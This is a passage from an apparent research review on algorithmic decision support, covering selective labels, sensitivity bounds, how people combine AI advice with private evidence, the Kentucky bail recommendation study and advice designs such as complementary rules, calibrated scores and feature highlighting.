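Random assignment breaks the link between the hidden fact and the decision. In the example with severe and mild cases, if a coin toss decides who gets treatment, both groups have the same mix, and the death rates are 25% with treatment and 40% without. Nobody has to record how severe the cases are. But the doctors have to follow the coin, which they may refuse to do for a patient who looks very ill. The trial also measures only the average effect across patients with the same record.

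Courts can't randomly decide whom to jail, so the bail studies used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Where no judge releases everyone with a given record, researchers must extrapolate to estimate how many would offend if all were released, and the estimate depends on their method. Suppose the strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and 20% of them offend, while a milder one releases 75 and 33% of them offend. The 75 include half of the defendants with the sign. Extending a straight line through the two rates gives 47% at full release, which is too high. Extending one through the number of offenders, 10 and then 25, gives 40 of the 100, which is right. Both methods seem sensible, and researchers can't tell from the two judges' records which is correct.

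A judge's leniency is an example of an instrument. According to *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021), among people with the same record, an instrument must affect the decision, affect the outcome only through the decision, and be unrelated to the hidden facts. Each value of the instrument must also be possible for every record. The paper's example is whether a young man in the 1960s lived near a four-year college, which influenced whether he continued his education and so might reveal how education affected his wages. The conditions are easy to break. Families who care about education may choose to live near a college, and a lenient judge who also orders drug treatment affects reoffending through more than the decision itself.

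Without further assumptions, even a valid instrument usually gives only a range. In the hospital example, 17 treated patients died and 50 patients went untreated, so treating all 100 would lead to between 17 and 67 deaths. Suppose a second team sees the same mix of patients and treats all the severe cases and 30 of the mild ones. If 23 of its treated patients die, the range narrows to between 23 and 43, because only 20 patients went untreated. The range for treating nobody stays at 14 to 64, so the hospital still can't tell whether the treatment works.

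### Writing the judgement down

A hospital can also ask doctors to record what they see, or at least what they expect. If the record had included severity, the comparison within each group would have been correct, with death rates of 40% against 60% for severe cases and 10% against 20% for mild ones.

The same remedy would fail in the court example. If the judge had noted the sign every time, the file would show that all 50 defendants with it were jailed, but not how they would have behaved if released. Recording the hidden fact helps only if people who share it have received different decisions.

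It also helps only if the judgement is informative. *Accuracy of clinicians' ability to predict the need for renal replacement therapy* found that adding doctors' own forecasts improved a model of which intensive-care patients would need a machine to do the work of their kidneys. But in *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a model predicted which patients would stop harming themselves with an accuracy of 0.67, and adding the therapists' predictions left it at 0.65. That trial had only about 130 patients, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. (Some methods go further and let the advice depend on the intended decision, what the human would do without advice.)

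A hospital that starts recording more facts about its patients can still learn from its old records. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that if the outcome is a weighted sum of d facts and the old files contain L of them, the files can reduce the number of weights left to learn for each treatment from d to d − L. With 20 facts, 15 of them in the old files, that leaves 5. The hospital still has to find out how the old and new facts were correlated among its past patients, for instance by asking its doctors how they would treat new cases.

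### Limiting how much the hidden fact can matter

If none of this is possible, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden facts influenced the decision and work out what follows. The marginal sensitivity model, which Gao and Yin use, sets the limit with a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given x and u) ÷ (odds of treatment given x alone) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, the hidden facts made no difference to who got treatment. If half the patients with the same record got treatment, the odds of treatment are 1, and a Γ of 4 allows the hidden facts to move a patient's chance of treatment anywhere between 20% and 80%. The doctors in the hospital example reach both limits, since they treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

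The bounds come from reweighting the treated patients. A treated patient who had a chance p of treatment stands for 1/p patients like her. Going by the record alone, p is 50%, so each treated patient stands for 2. With Γ at 4, she could stand for between 1.25 and 5, as long as the weights add up to 100. The best case for treatment gives the 17 who died the smallest weight, which makes 21 deaths if all 100 patients are treated. The worst case gives the 33 survivors the smallest weight, so they stand for 41 patients and the other 59 die.

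| Γ | Deaths per 100 if all get treatment | Deaths per 100 if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 28 |
| 2 | 26–51 | 21–42 |
| 4 | 21–59 | 18–55 |
| No limit | 17–67 | 14–64 |
| Truth | 25 | 40 |

Even a small influence from hidden facts could explain the apparent harm from treatment. The two ranges start to overlap at a Γ of about 1.2, when hidden facts could move a patient's chance of treatment from 50% to just 55%. But if Γ is set too low, the range can exclude the true value, as the range for treating everyone narrowly does in the table at a Γ of 2.

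An analyst can't estimate Γ from the records, because it describes the influence of facts they leave out. The analyst can get a rough idea of it by hiding a recorded fact, such as age, and measuring how much that fact changes the odds of treatment. This works only if the unrecorded facts are no more influential than the recorded ones, and a doctor at the bedside may well be reacting to something that matters more than age.

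A range also doesn't determine which option to choose. Cui compares several rules: choose the option with the best worst case, choose the one with the best best case, or minimize the largest possible regret. These rules often lead to different choices, and Cui concludes that no single rule is best in every sense. In the hospital example with Γ at 4, all three lead to treating nobody, which is wrong.

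The hospital does know that 31 in 100 patients die under its doctors' present decisions, because it has observed those outcomes. Neither alternative is certain to lower that rate, so a cautious hospital would let the doctors keep deciding for these patients. Gao and Yin build deferral rules on comparisons of this kind.

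## How do people combine advice with what they can see?

Advice can't make someone worse off on average if she combines it correctly with her own evidence. She can always ignore it, so she changes her decision only when doing so improves her prospects, though she may still be unlucky in a particular case. This argument assumes that she knows how the advice relates to the truth and to her own evidence, and that receiving it doesn't change what she wants. Apart from the time it takes to read, then, advice can do harm on average only if people combine it badly with their own evidence or if it changes their incentives.

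Amin and colleagues express the first of these as a subtraction:

gain from advice = (gain to someone who uses it perfectly) − (penalty for misusing it).

For squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between a person's forecast and the best forecast from the advice and what they can see. Suppose a doctor could use advice to cut her mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.15 by combining it perfectly with what she sees. If her forecasts miss the best possible ones by 20 percentage points, the penalty is 0.04 and her error falls only to 0.19. If they miss by 30 points, the penalty is 0.09 and her error rises to 0.24, so she would have done better without the advice.

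### The same weight every time

People who have their own forecast and an algorithm's often settle somewhere in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting:

final forecast = w × (algorithm's forecast) + (1 − w) × (own forecast),

where the weight w stays the same from case to case, whether or not the person knows something useful about the case at hand.

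For example, an algorithm forecasts a shop's sales from past sales, price and season. The manager also knows about large advance orders, but the algorithm doesn't. However, she is worse than the algorithm at judging ordinary demand, and her estimate of it is 30 units too low for the two products considered here. She combines the algorithm's forecast with her own, giving each a weight of one half.

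| | Advance order for 60 extra units | No advance order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 100 |
| Manager alone | 130 | 70 |
| Average of the two | 115 | 85 |
| Algorithm plus the known order | 160 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 160 | 100 |

When there is an order, the decision-maker gives the algorithm too much weight and ends up further from the truth than if she had ignored it, and when there isn't, she gives it too little. A different constant weight wouldn't help, because it would increase one error by as much as it reduced the other.

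No average of the two forecasts could have reached 160, because 160 is higher than both. Averaging would also fail with the rare disease in the first section, where each finding alone implied a 17% chance of disease but the two together implied 80%.

In an online experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to give these predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, though not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, as in the table row that starts at 100 and adds 60, and error fell by 34%.

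The last remedy works only if people know what the algorithm has already counted. A manager who didn't know that its forecast of 160 already included the order would add 60 again and predict 220. Knowing the inputs may not be enough, since the Danish doctors in Huang and colleagues' experiment double-counted despite a reminder on the screen. Perhaps the sales task is easier because adding an order is simple arithmetic, whereas a doctor has to work out how much a test result should change a probability.

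People may also stick to their own forecast because they overrate it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human–AI Collaboration*, found that people in a fact-checking task responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI. If that holds elsewhere, publishing the AI's accuracy will solve only the smaller part of the problem, and people will also need feedback on their own accuracy.

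### How much overlap is too much?

Amin and colleagues use a model of correlation neglect to show when double counting outweighs what the advice adds. In the model, each case has many small, independent clues. The human and the AI each have some of these clues and average them to form an estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. Skill is the precision of an estimate (one divided by the variance of its error), which grows in proportion to the number of clues. The human knows how accurate both estimates are but treats them as if they shared no clues.

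Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H the human's skill and τ_A the AI's. The expected squared errors are:

- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- human with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term in the last line is the error added by the overlap. The table shows which arrangement has the smallest error at different levels of AI skill, when τ₀ and the human's skill are both 1.

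| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | never | below 2.56 | above 2.56 |
| Two thirds | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | above 1.11 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

If the human already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her. If she has more than half, the AI does harm until its skill reaches (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). This threshold rises with the human's skill, so an AI that helps a novice may harm an expert even if the overlap is the same.

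Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI will eventually do best alone. But in their model, the clues the AI has access to limit its skill. Suppose all the recorded clues together have a precision of 2, and the human has a skill of 1, half from recorded clues and half from things only she can see. The overlap is then one quarter, and the AI would need a skill of 2.56 to do better alone, but its skill cannot exceed 2. With every recorded clue, its expected error is 0.333. A human who double-counts with its help has an error of 0.313, and one who combines the two estimates perfectly has an error of 0.304. Unrecorded evidence can therefore keep a human useful however good the AI gets, though the margin in this example is small.

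In the model, the human gives the AI's advice its full weight, but the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave it far too little, so the model probably overstates how much the advice helps and harms people like them. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future research, so a hospital can't yet tell which row of the table applies to it.

### When nobody knows how good the advice is

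Models change, and people use them for new tasks, so a decision-maker often can't know how accurate the advice is. Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows how accurate her own forecasts are and can compare the AI's forecasts with them, but doesn't know how closely the AI's follow the truth. She wants a rule that does better than ignoring the AI under every possibility she can't exclude.

Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have some minimum correlation with the truth and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the decision-maker's. She compares the AI's forecast with what she would have expected it to be, given her own, and adjusts her forecast slightly in the direction of the difference. This works best if their errors are negatively correlated, because when her forecast is too low, the AI's tends to be too high, and the adjustment moves hers in the right direction.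 If they make the same mistakes, the AI's forecast tends to be too low as well, so the difference is smaller and less useful for correcting her error.

She can tolerate some shared error. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she is willing to assume, and γ the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she can't exclude. A guaranteed improvement is possible only if

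γ < δ × (share of the variation in her forecasts that is error).

The better a forecaster is, the harder it is to guarantee that the AI will help her. With δ at 0.5, a forecaster whose share is 40% can tolerate a γ of up to 0.2, but an expert whose share is 10% can tolerate only 0.05.

Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on two sets of forecasts. One was ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. In the other, the task was to predict the size of each effect in 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's, including one that asked for contrarian reasoning.

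| Forecasts and prompt | Correlation of errors | Mean squared error, recalibrated human forecasts | With the AI, using the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.50 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.22 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.34 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the one in the last row made the correlation negative. It reduced the error by about 6%.

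The 0.96 may be misleading, because errors measured against the outcome can be highly correlated even when the forecasters have different evidence. For example, if two forecasters both say 50% on a yes-or-no question, both will be off by half in the same direction whatever happens. The raw scores also suggest something unusual about the sample or the scoring. Always answering 50% would give a mean squared error of 0.25, but the people scored 0.51 and the model 0.45 with the ordinary prompt.

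The survey experiments are a better guide, and the correlation in them was modest. Neither task gave people anything like a patient to examine, so people's errors may overlap less with a model's at the bedside. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model, but a newer model's errors wouldn't be less like people's just because it is more accurate.

### Recommendations that change the cost of a mistake

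So far, we have assumed that advice doesn't change what the decision-maker wants. Albright found evidence in Kentucky that a recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the person making it.

After an arrest there, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a state law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without posting money, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The law did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

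If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information about risk, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. If recommendations also shift blame, judges should have made lenient decisions more often, because they could point to the law if a defendant they released then offended.

Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of the increase could still have come from the information in the risk level, because the law also required judges to consider it, which had been optional.

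To allow for this, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the label's effect, the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points at the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants just above that cut-off, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

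Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The data include less than three months from before the law, so the estimates at the cut-offs are noisy. Explanations other than blame also fit. Judges may defer to a legislature in a way they wouldn't defer to software, or they may dislike having to give a reason. Many didn't defer, and judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

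A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result, which counts decisions not to require money, because some of the people who got lenient bail would have paid and gone home anyway.

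### How a default can suppress evidence

Albright's results don't show whether the recommendation led judges to release the right people. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain how a recommendation could make decisions worse even when the judge reasons perfectly. They treat the recommendation as a default that judges are reluctant to depart from, either because mistakes then attract more blame or because people feel losses more strongly when they compare them with what the recommended choice would have brought.

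Let c₁ be the loss from jailing someone harmless and c₂ the loss from releasing someone who offends. A judge should jail a defendant if the risk of offending is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂). But if the advisor recommends jail, the judge bears an extra loss Δ when she releases a defendant who then offends, so her threshold falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

Take 100 defendants with identical records. The judge can see that 50 of them have a 30% risk of offending and the other 50 have an 80% risk. If releasing someone who offends is as bad as jailing someone who would not have, the threshold for jailing is a 50% risk, so without advice she releases the first group and jails the second. Fifteen of those she releases offend, and 10 of those she jails would not have, so she makes 25 mistakes.

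Using only the record, the advisor estimates the risk at 55% and recommends jail for all 100 defendants. If blame makes a bad release three times as bad for the judge, her threshold for jailing someone drops to 25%, so she jails everyone and now makes 45 mistakes.

She has seen the same things as before and still believes them, but they no longer affect her decision. The change hurts only the 35 harmless defendants in jail, and nobody will find out that they were harmless. She would still act on stronger evidence. If she had put a defendant's risk at 5%, she would have released him despite the recommendation. A default of this kind lets people act on strong evidence like Meehl's broken leg, but stops them from acting on the weaker signs that judges and doctors probably see far more often.

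The pressure can also work in the other direction. Kentucky's recommendation favoured release, so a judge who noticed something alarming may have followed it anyway because the law protected her from blame.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that increasing the penalty people face for going against a recommendation never makes them less likely to follow it and never improves their decisions. In some settings, every way of giving recommendations is worse than giving none. But a recommendation that carries this penalty isn't always worse than no recommendation. In one of their examples, the human and the machine each see one of two equally important factors that together determine the outcome. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the human is wrong 25% of the time alone and 12.5% of the time with a simple recommendation. Even if fear of blame made her follow the machine every time, she would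 be wrong 25% of the time, the same as when she decides alone, because the machine is as accurate as she is.

Teaching this judge to combine evidence better wouldn't help, because she hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. Replacing the recommendation with a risk score alone might not help much either, since people can read a high score as an instruction. Albright cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after an algorithm had rated them high risk.

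## What should the advisor recommend to someone who knows more about the case?

In the November 2026 version of their paper on complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess explain why an advisor's best recommendation is rarely what it would do if it were deciding alone, although designers often have it recommend that. Advice matters only when it changes what someone does, and the cases where it does can be very different from the average case.

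### The cases that advice changes

Let A be what the decision-maker would do without a recommendation, with 1 for acting and 0 for not acting. Let C be her compliance, which is 1 if she would adopt a recommendation in this case and 0 if she would ignore it. Both can depend on her unrecorded evidence. Her decision is R if the advisor recommends R and C is 1, and A otherwise. This setup assumes that a recommendation never leads people to do the opposite, and that it affects the outcome only through the decision.

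Suppose the advisor recommends acting. Nothing changes if she was going to act anyway, or if she ignores the advice. The only cases that change are those with A = 0 and C = 1, and each of them gains τ, the benefit of acting rather than not acting. A recommendation against acting changes only the cases with A = 1 and C = 1, and each of those loses τ. Adding these changes to what she would have achieved without a recommendation gives

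E[Y] = E[Y(A)] + E[τ(1 − A)C · 1(R = 1)] − E[τAC · 1(R = 0)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. So for each record x, the advisor has to compare three numbers and choose the largest:

- recommend acting: P(A = 0, C = 1 | x) × E[τ | x, A = 0, C = 1]
- recommend against acting: −P(A = 1, C = 1 | x) × E[τ | x, A = 1, C = 1]
- make no recommendation: 0.

A system deciding alone would use E[τ | x], the average gain over all cases with that record. That average doesn't appear in the list.

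### Twenty-five job applicants

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online game with 1,083 people. Each person decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad, and had a chance of a $2 bonus for deciding correctly. They knew each applicant's role (engineering, sales or communications). The algorithm instead had the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E, which the players did not know. The published shares and error rates fit the following layout, with five applicants of each type.

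| Type | Two engineers | Two in sales | One in communications | Good, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad | bad | 2 |
| B and C (each) | good | good | bad | 4 |
| D | good | good | good | 5 |
| E | good | bad | good | 3 |

Someone who knows only the role should hire everyone in engineering and sales and reject everyone in communications, which is right for 19 of the 25, or 76%. An algorithm given only the type should reject type A and hire everyone else, which is also right for 19.

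Three of the five type E applicants are good, so an algorithm deciding alone would hire all five. But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom the player will hire whatever the advice. Of the remaining three applicants, only one is good.

In the formula, hiring a good applicant counts as +1, hiring a bad one as −1 and rejecting anyone as 0. Without advice, a player who uses the role well will hire the type E engineers and salespeople and reject the communications applicant. A "hire" recommendation can change only the last of these decisions, which gains 1. If she followed every recommendation, "don't hire" would gain 2 on the salespeople and lose 2 on the engineers. But she knows that all engineers are good and overrides the advice for them, so "don't hire" gains 2. It is therefore the best recommendation, even though most type E applicants are good.

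The experiment tested four rules for giving advice and compared them with giving no advice. The "predictive" rule recommends what the algorithm would do alone. The "complementary" rule leaves engineers out of the calculation. The "triage" rule includes engineers but makes no recommendation for types B and C, because a player who uses the role well already gets all of them right. The "complementary triage" rule leaves engineers out and also makes no recommendation for types B and C. The table also gives the score a perfect reasoner would get with each rule.

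| Rule | A | B and C | D | E | Perfect reasoner | Actual players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | – | – | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 84% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 92% | 81.6% |
| Triage | reject | – | hire | hire | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | reject | – | hire | reject | 96% | 80.1% |

With the predictive rule, people did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone. With the other three, they achieved complementarity, doing significantly better than the algorithm alone.

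The complementary rule would be right for only 18 of the 25 applicants (72%) if people always followed it. So a rule that makes worse decisions by itself can be better advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) makes the same point about advisors fitted to one expert, which also learn when not to give advice. Such a rule is risky because it relies on people to override it. If players had feared blame for going against a recommendation, as the Kentucky judges may have, some good engineers would have lost out.

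### Why the best rule on paper didn't win

Complementary triage should have come first, but it finished 1.5 points behind the simpler complementary rule. That gap is within the margin of error, so the two may be equally good. Complementary triage also scored well below the 96% that a perfect reasoner would get.

One reason is that without a recommendation, people rely on their own judgement, which was noisy. The error rates in the group without advice imply that it hired only about 62% of the sales applicants, when hiring all of them would have been best. People seemed to hire each kind of applicant roughly as often as applicants of that kind were good. For types B and C, a "hire" recommendation is wrong for the two communications applicants but right for all four sales applicants.

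The more elaborate rule is also harder to understand. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their own rule wrong, and as a group they did no better with the cleverer rules than with the predictive one. The other 585 did better with the cleverer rules. People answered these questions after being randomly assigned a rule, so those who passed may differ from one rule to the next. Still, the pattern makes sense, because players had to know when the advice was likely to be wrong to use it well.

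### Without the chart

The game was unusually easy in one respect, because the designers knew exactly how role and type combined and the players had a chart of all 25 applicants on the screen. A hospital has no such chart for what its doctors notice at the bedside.

For that situation, McLaughlin and Spiess derive rules that do as well as possible in the worst case. Suppose the designer has records of decisions people made without advice, and knows how each case would have turned out under either choice. (Selective labels often make this impossible.) For each kind of record, the rule recommends acting if the cases people left alone would on average have gained from action, and recommends against acting if the cases they acted on would on average have done better without it. Otherwise it makes no recommendation.

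This is safe if people are at least as likely to comply when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would be right, and if having the advisor doesn't make their own decisions worse. A designer who trusts people more can use a bolder rule. Let κ be the smallest value the designer will assume for the compliance rate when people would be wrong divided by the rate when they would be right. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a recommendation to reverse people's usual decision is worthwhile if at least a share 1/(1 + κ) of those decisions were wrong.

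In the game, every type D applicant whom people rejected without advice was good, so recommending "hire" can't do harm at any κ. For type A, 43% of the applicants people hired without advice were bad, so recommending "reject" is worthwhile only if κ is at least 1.3. For type E, based on the published error rates, switching to "reject" is worthwhile only if κ is at least about 4. That switch produces the complementary rule, which did best. But a designer who had only records of unaided decisions could not have known to choose that rule, because those records can't be used to determine κ.

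Alternatively, a designer can experiment by randomly assigning several rules and then, for each kind of record, keeping the recommendation that had the best results. Applied to the five groups in the game, this method produces the triage rule, which scored nearly three points less than the complementary one. The method assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever rule produced it, and the result suggests that they don't. For example, a player who sees no recommendation under the triage rule can infer that the applicant is type B or C, but a player in the group without advice can't infer anything from the lack of one.

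### How many rules can a hospital test?

If each message's meaning depends on the whole rule, a designer may have to test whole rules. Even this small game, with five types and three possible messages for each, has 3⁵ = 243 rules.

There may be no way around this, according to the worst-case result from Bordt and von Luxburg described earlier. Over T cases, an advisor choosing among N rules can lose at least

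c√(TN)

in total reward compared with the best rule, where c is a fixed constant. This holds even if there are only two possible actions and the human always uses advice in the same way. The average loss per case is then at least c√(N/T), so the number of cases needed to bring it down to a given level grows in proportion to N. Going from 10 candidate rules to 1,000 takes 100 times as many cases. With all information and rules shared, it would take about three times as many.

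The machine can't work out what the human would have done with different advice, because that depends on facts it doesn't have. The same bound applies when the human and the machine have the same information but neither knows the other's rules. Bordt and von Luxburg call this second case opacity.

They also show that a simple strategy comes close to the bound: in each case the human chooses which of the machine's rules to use and tracks the results. Learning can be much faster if the ranking of the rules doesn't depend on how the human uses the advice, for instance when a fixed procedure assigns each case to either the human or the machine. Otherwise, the practical lesson is to pick a few promising rules from past data and test them with the people who will use them, because in the worst case little else would do much better.

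### Confidence scores that match the reader's

The advisor can also give a probability, but calibration may not be enough to make it useful. A sensible reader trusts a prediction more when the stated confidence is higher. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show that this habit leads to bad decisions with some calibrated scores.

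Suppose an advisor estimates a 40% risk of deteriorating for some patients and 60% for others. The doctor is worried about half of the patients in each group. The table shows how many of them deteriorate.

| | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor worried | 80% | 60% |
| Doctor not worried | 0% | 60% |

Both scores are correct on average. Perhaps the second group's charts already contain whatever worries the doctor, so her worry adds no information about their risk. If treatment is worthwhile above a 70% risk, she should treat only the patients who worry her and have the *lower* score, which few doctors would guess.

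Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence scores human-aligned if, roughly, the outcome never becomes less likely when the advisor's confidence and the human's both go up. With aligned scores, a human who trusts higher scores more can still make the best decisions. One way to get them is multicalibration, which here means making the scores correct separately at each level of the human's confidence. In the example, the advisor would show 80% and 0% in place of 40%, and leave the 60% scores as they are. Before giving the doctor a score, it would need to know whether she was worried.

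Their evidence from real decisions is suggestive at best, because it comes from comparing four different tasks. A later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), varied the AI's alignment directly as 703 people played an online card game with it. People made better decisions when alignment was higher, and adjusting the scores by multicalibration improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn more efficiently how best to use the AI.

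Advice can change the reader's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence. Some people became more overconfident and then rejected more of the AI's correct predictions. An advisor that had adjusted its scores to a doctor's confidence might therefore have to readjust them after she had used it for a while.

### Above or below a line

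Giving people less detail can help. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) replaced a risk score with a message that the score was above or below a cut-off. Suppose a loan officer gives the AI too little weight, and so rejects an applicant she should approve, who has a 60% chance of repaying. If she learns only that the chance is above 50%, she can't distinguish this applicant from others at 80% or 90%, which may be enough to persuade her to approve the loan.

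They prove that if the designer knew what the officer had concluded from the application, there would always be a cut-off that works better than the full score for an officer who misreads scores. If the designer doesn't know, the best cut-off is usually close to the point where the AI alone would change its decision.

In their experiment, 149 American loan specialists judged real past applications, ten in each of five conditions. They were right 68% of the time without the AI, 70% with the full score and 74% with the message about a 50% cut-off. That 4-point gain over the full score falls to about 3 points after allowing for differences between the applications. With cut-offs of 30% and 70%, the specialists did no better than without the AI.

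But the AI had every fact in the application, and these specialists had no other evidence. Always following the AI would have been right in 82% of cases, so the best any message could do was bring people closer to the AI's own decisions. A doctor who knows something the advisor doesn't may need the detail that a cut-off removes. Seeing a sign with a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise a patient at 10% to 40% and a patient at 30% to 72%. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the sign should change her decision only for the second patient, but an advisor using that cut-off would have described both as "below 50%".

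The evidence is also mixed where people have little to add. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking study, cruder predictions were no better than the full ones.

### Showing facts instead of a verdict

An advisor with access to a long record could pick out a few facts and leave the conclusion to the reader. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, point out that the facts will be true even if the model that chose them is unreliable. The reader can also see which facts she is relying on, which should make it easier to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

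A fixed list would show the facts that vary most from case to case. It would leave out a condition that affects 2% of patients, because the variance is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for something true of half of them. But for a patient who has the condition, the squared distance between the truth and what the reader would have expected is (1 − 0.02)², or about 0.96. Guo and Spiess prove that if the facts are independent yes-or-no answers, and the aim is to give the reader an accurate picture of the whole record, the best policy is to show whatever is most surprising about each case, which would include a broken leg if someone had recorded it.

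This result assumes that the reader takes the facts at face value. A more sophisticated reader could also learn from which facts the advisor chose to show. Suppose the advisor can show one of two yes-or-no facts, and shows the first if the two answers match and the second if they differ. A reader who knows this rule can work out both answers from the one she sees, but otherwise she learns only that one. Other rules of this kind can leave a reader who doesn't know them far worse off than a plain rule would.

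Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable (NP-hard), even if the advisor can show only one fact. For readers who take facts at face value, the advisor can try every small set of facts and pick the best. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for these readers.

In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error in the reader's estimates by more than half compared with always showing the same ten. It also did better than showing all 43 facts, because some true facts would have pushed the estimates the wrong way.

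That last finding may not apply to a reader who has her own evidence. These simulated readers know only what the advisor shows them about a case, and Guo and Spiess treat private information as an extension of their model. The advisor would leave out a fact that would mislead someone who knows nothing else, but a doctor may need that fact to make sense of something she has seen.

### Finding what the prediction missed

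Sometimes the missing evidence is in a document that the prediction model can't use. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to look for it. For example, given a radiologist's report and another model's X-ray-based estimate of heart trouble, the language model lists findings in the report that add to the estimate. The training reward was larger the more these findings could improve the best achievable decision beyond the estimate alone. Findings that weren't in the text received no reward.

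In a test of the idea, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and the verdict of one demographic group of raters, and the correct answer was the majority view of all raters. With only this information, people were right 49.8% of the time. When they also saw the language model's findings, they were right 60.9% of the time. A direct prediction from a model trained on the same text and verdicts didn't help them (48.2%), although it contained more useful information than any other aid.

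Two doctors also reviewed findings for six patients in total. They thought most of the findings made medical sense, but one doctor noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

The findings helped people use evidence that was already in front of them. Advising someone who has seen more than the advisor is a different task. A language model can't list a sign that nobody wrote down. The training also discards findings that are too rare to measure, so the model would miss most "broken legs" (rare facts that should override a prediction) even when they were in the text. But the model could still help a doctor by telling her which facts in the notes the score hasn't counted, since she can safely add those.

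### "Unless you see…"

Unlike these formats, conditional advice lets the advisor tell the decision-maker what to do with evidence that only she has. For example, the advisor might say "don't treat, unless the patient looks worse than these readings would suggest".

In the hiring game, for example, the algorithm could have advised players to hire only the engineers of type A, everyone of types B and C except communications applicants, everyone of type D, and everyone of type E except salespeople. Players who followed this advice would have been right about all 25. A perfect reasoner with the best of the four plain rules would have got 24 right, and the actual players averaged about 20.

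The experiment didn't include such advice, and there is little direct evidence on how well people use it. The closest evidence comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who encouraged sales forecasters to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information. The forecasters did better, but their task was simpler than judging how ill someone looks.

The advisor can also work out how strong an exception has to be. If it puts the risk at p, and treatment is worthwhile above t, the doctor's evidence should change the decision only if its likelihood ratio is at least

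[t/(1 − t)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

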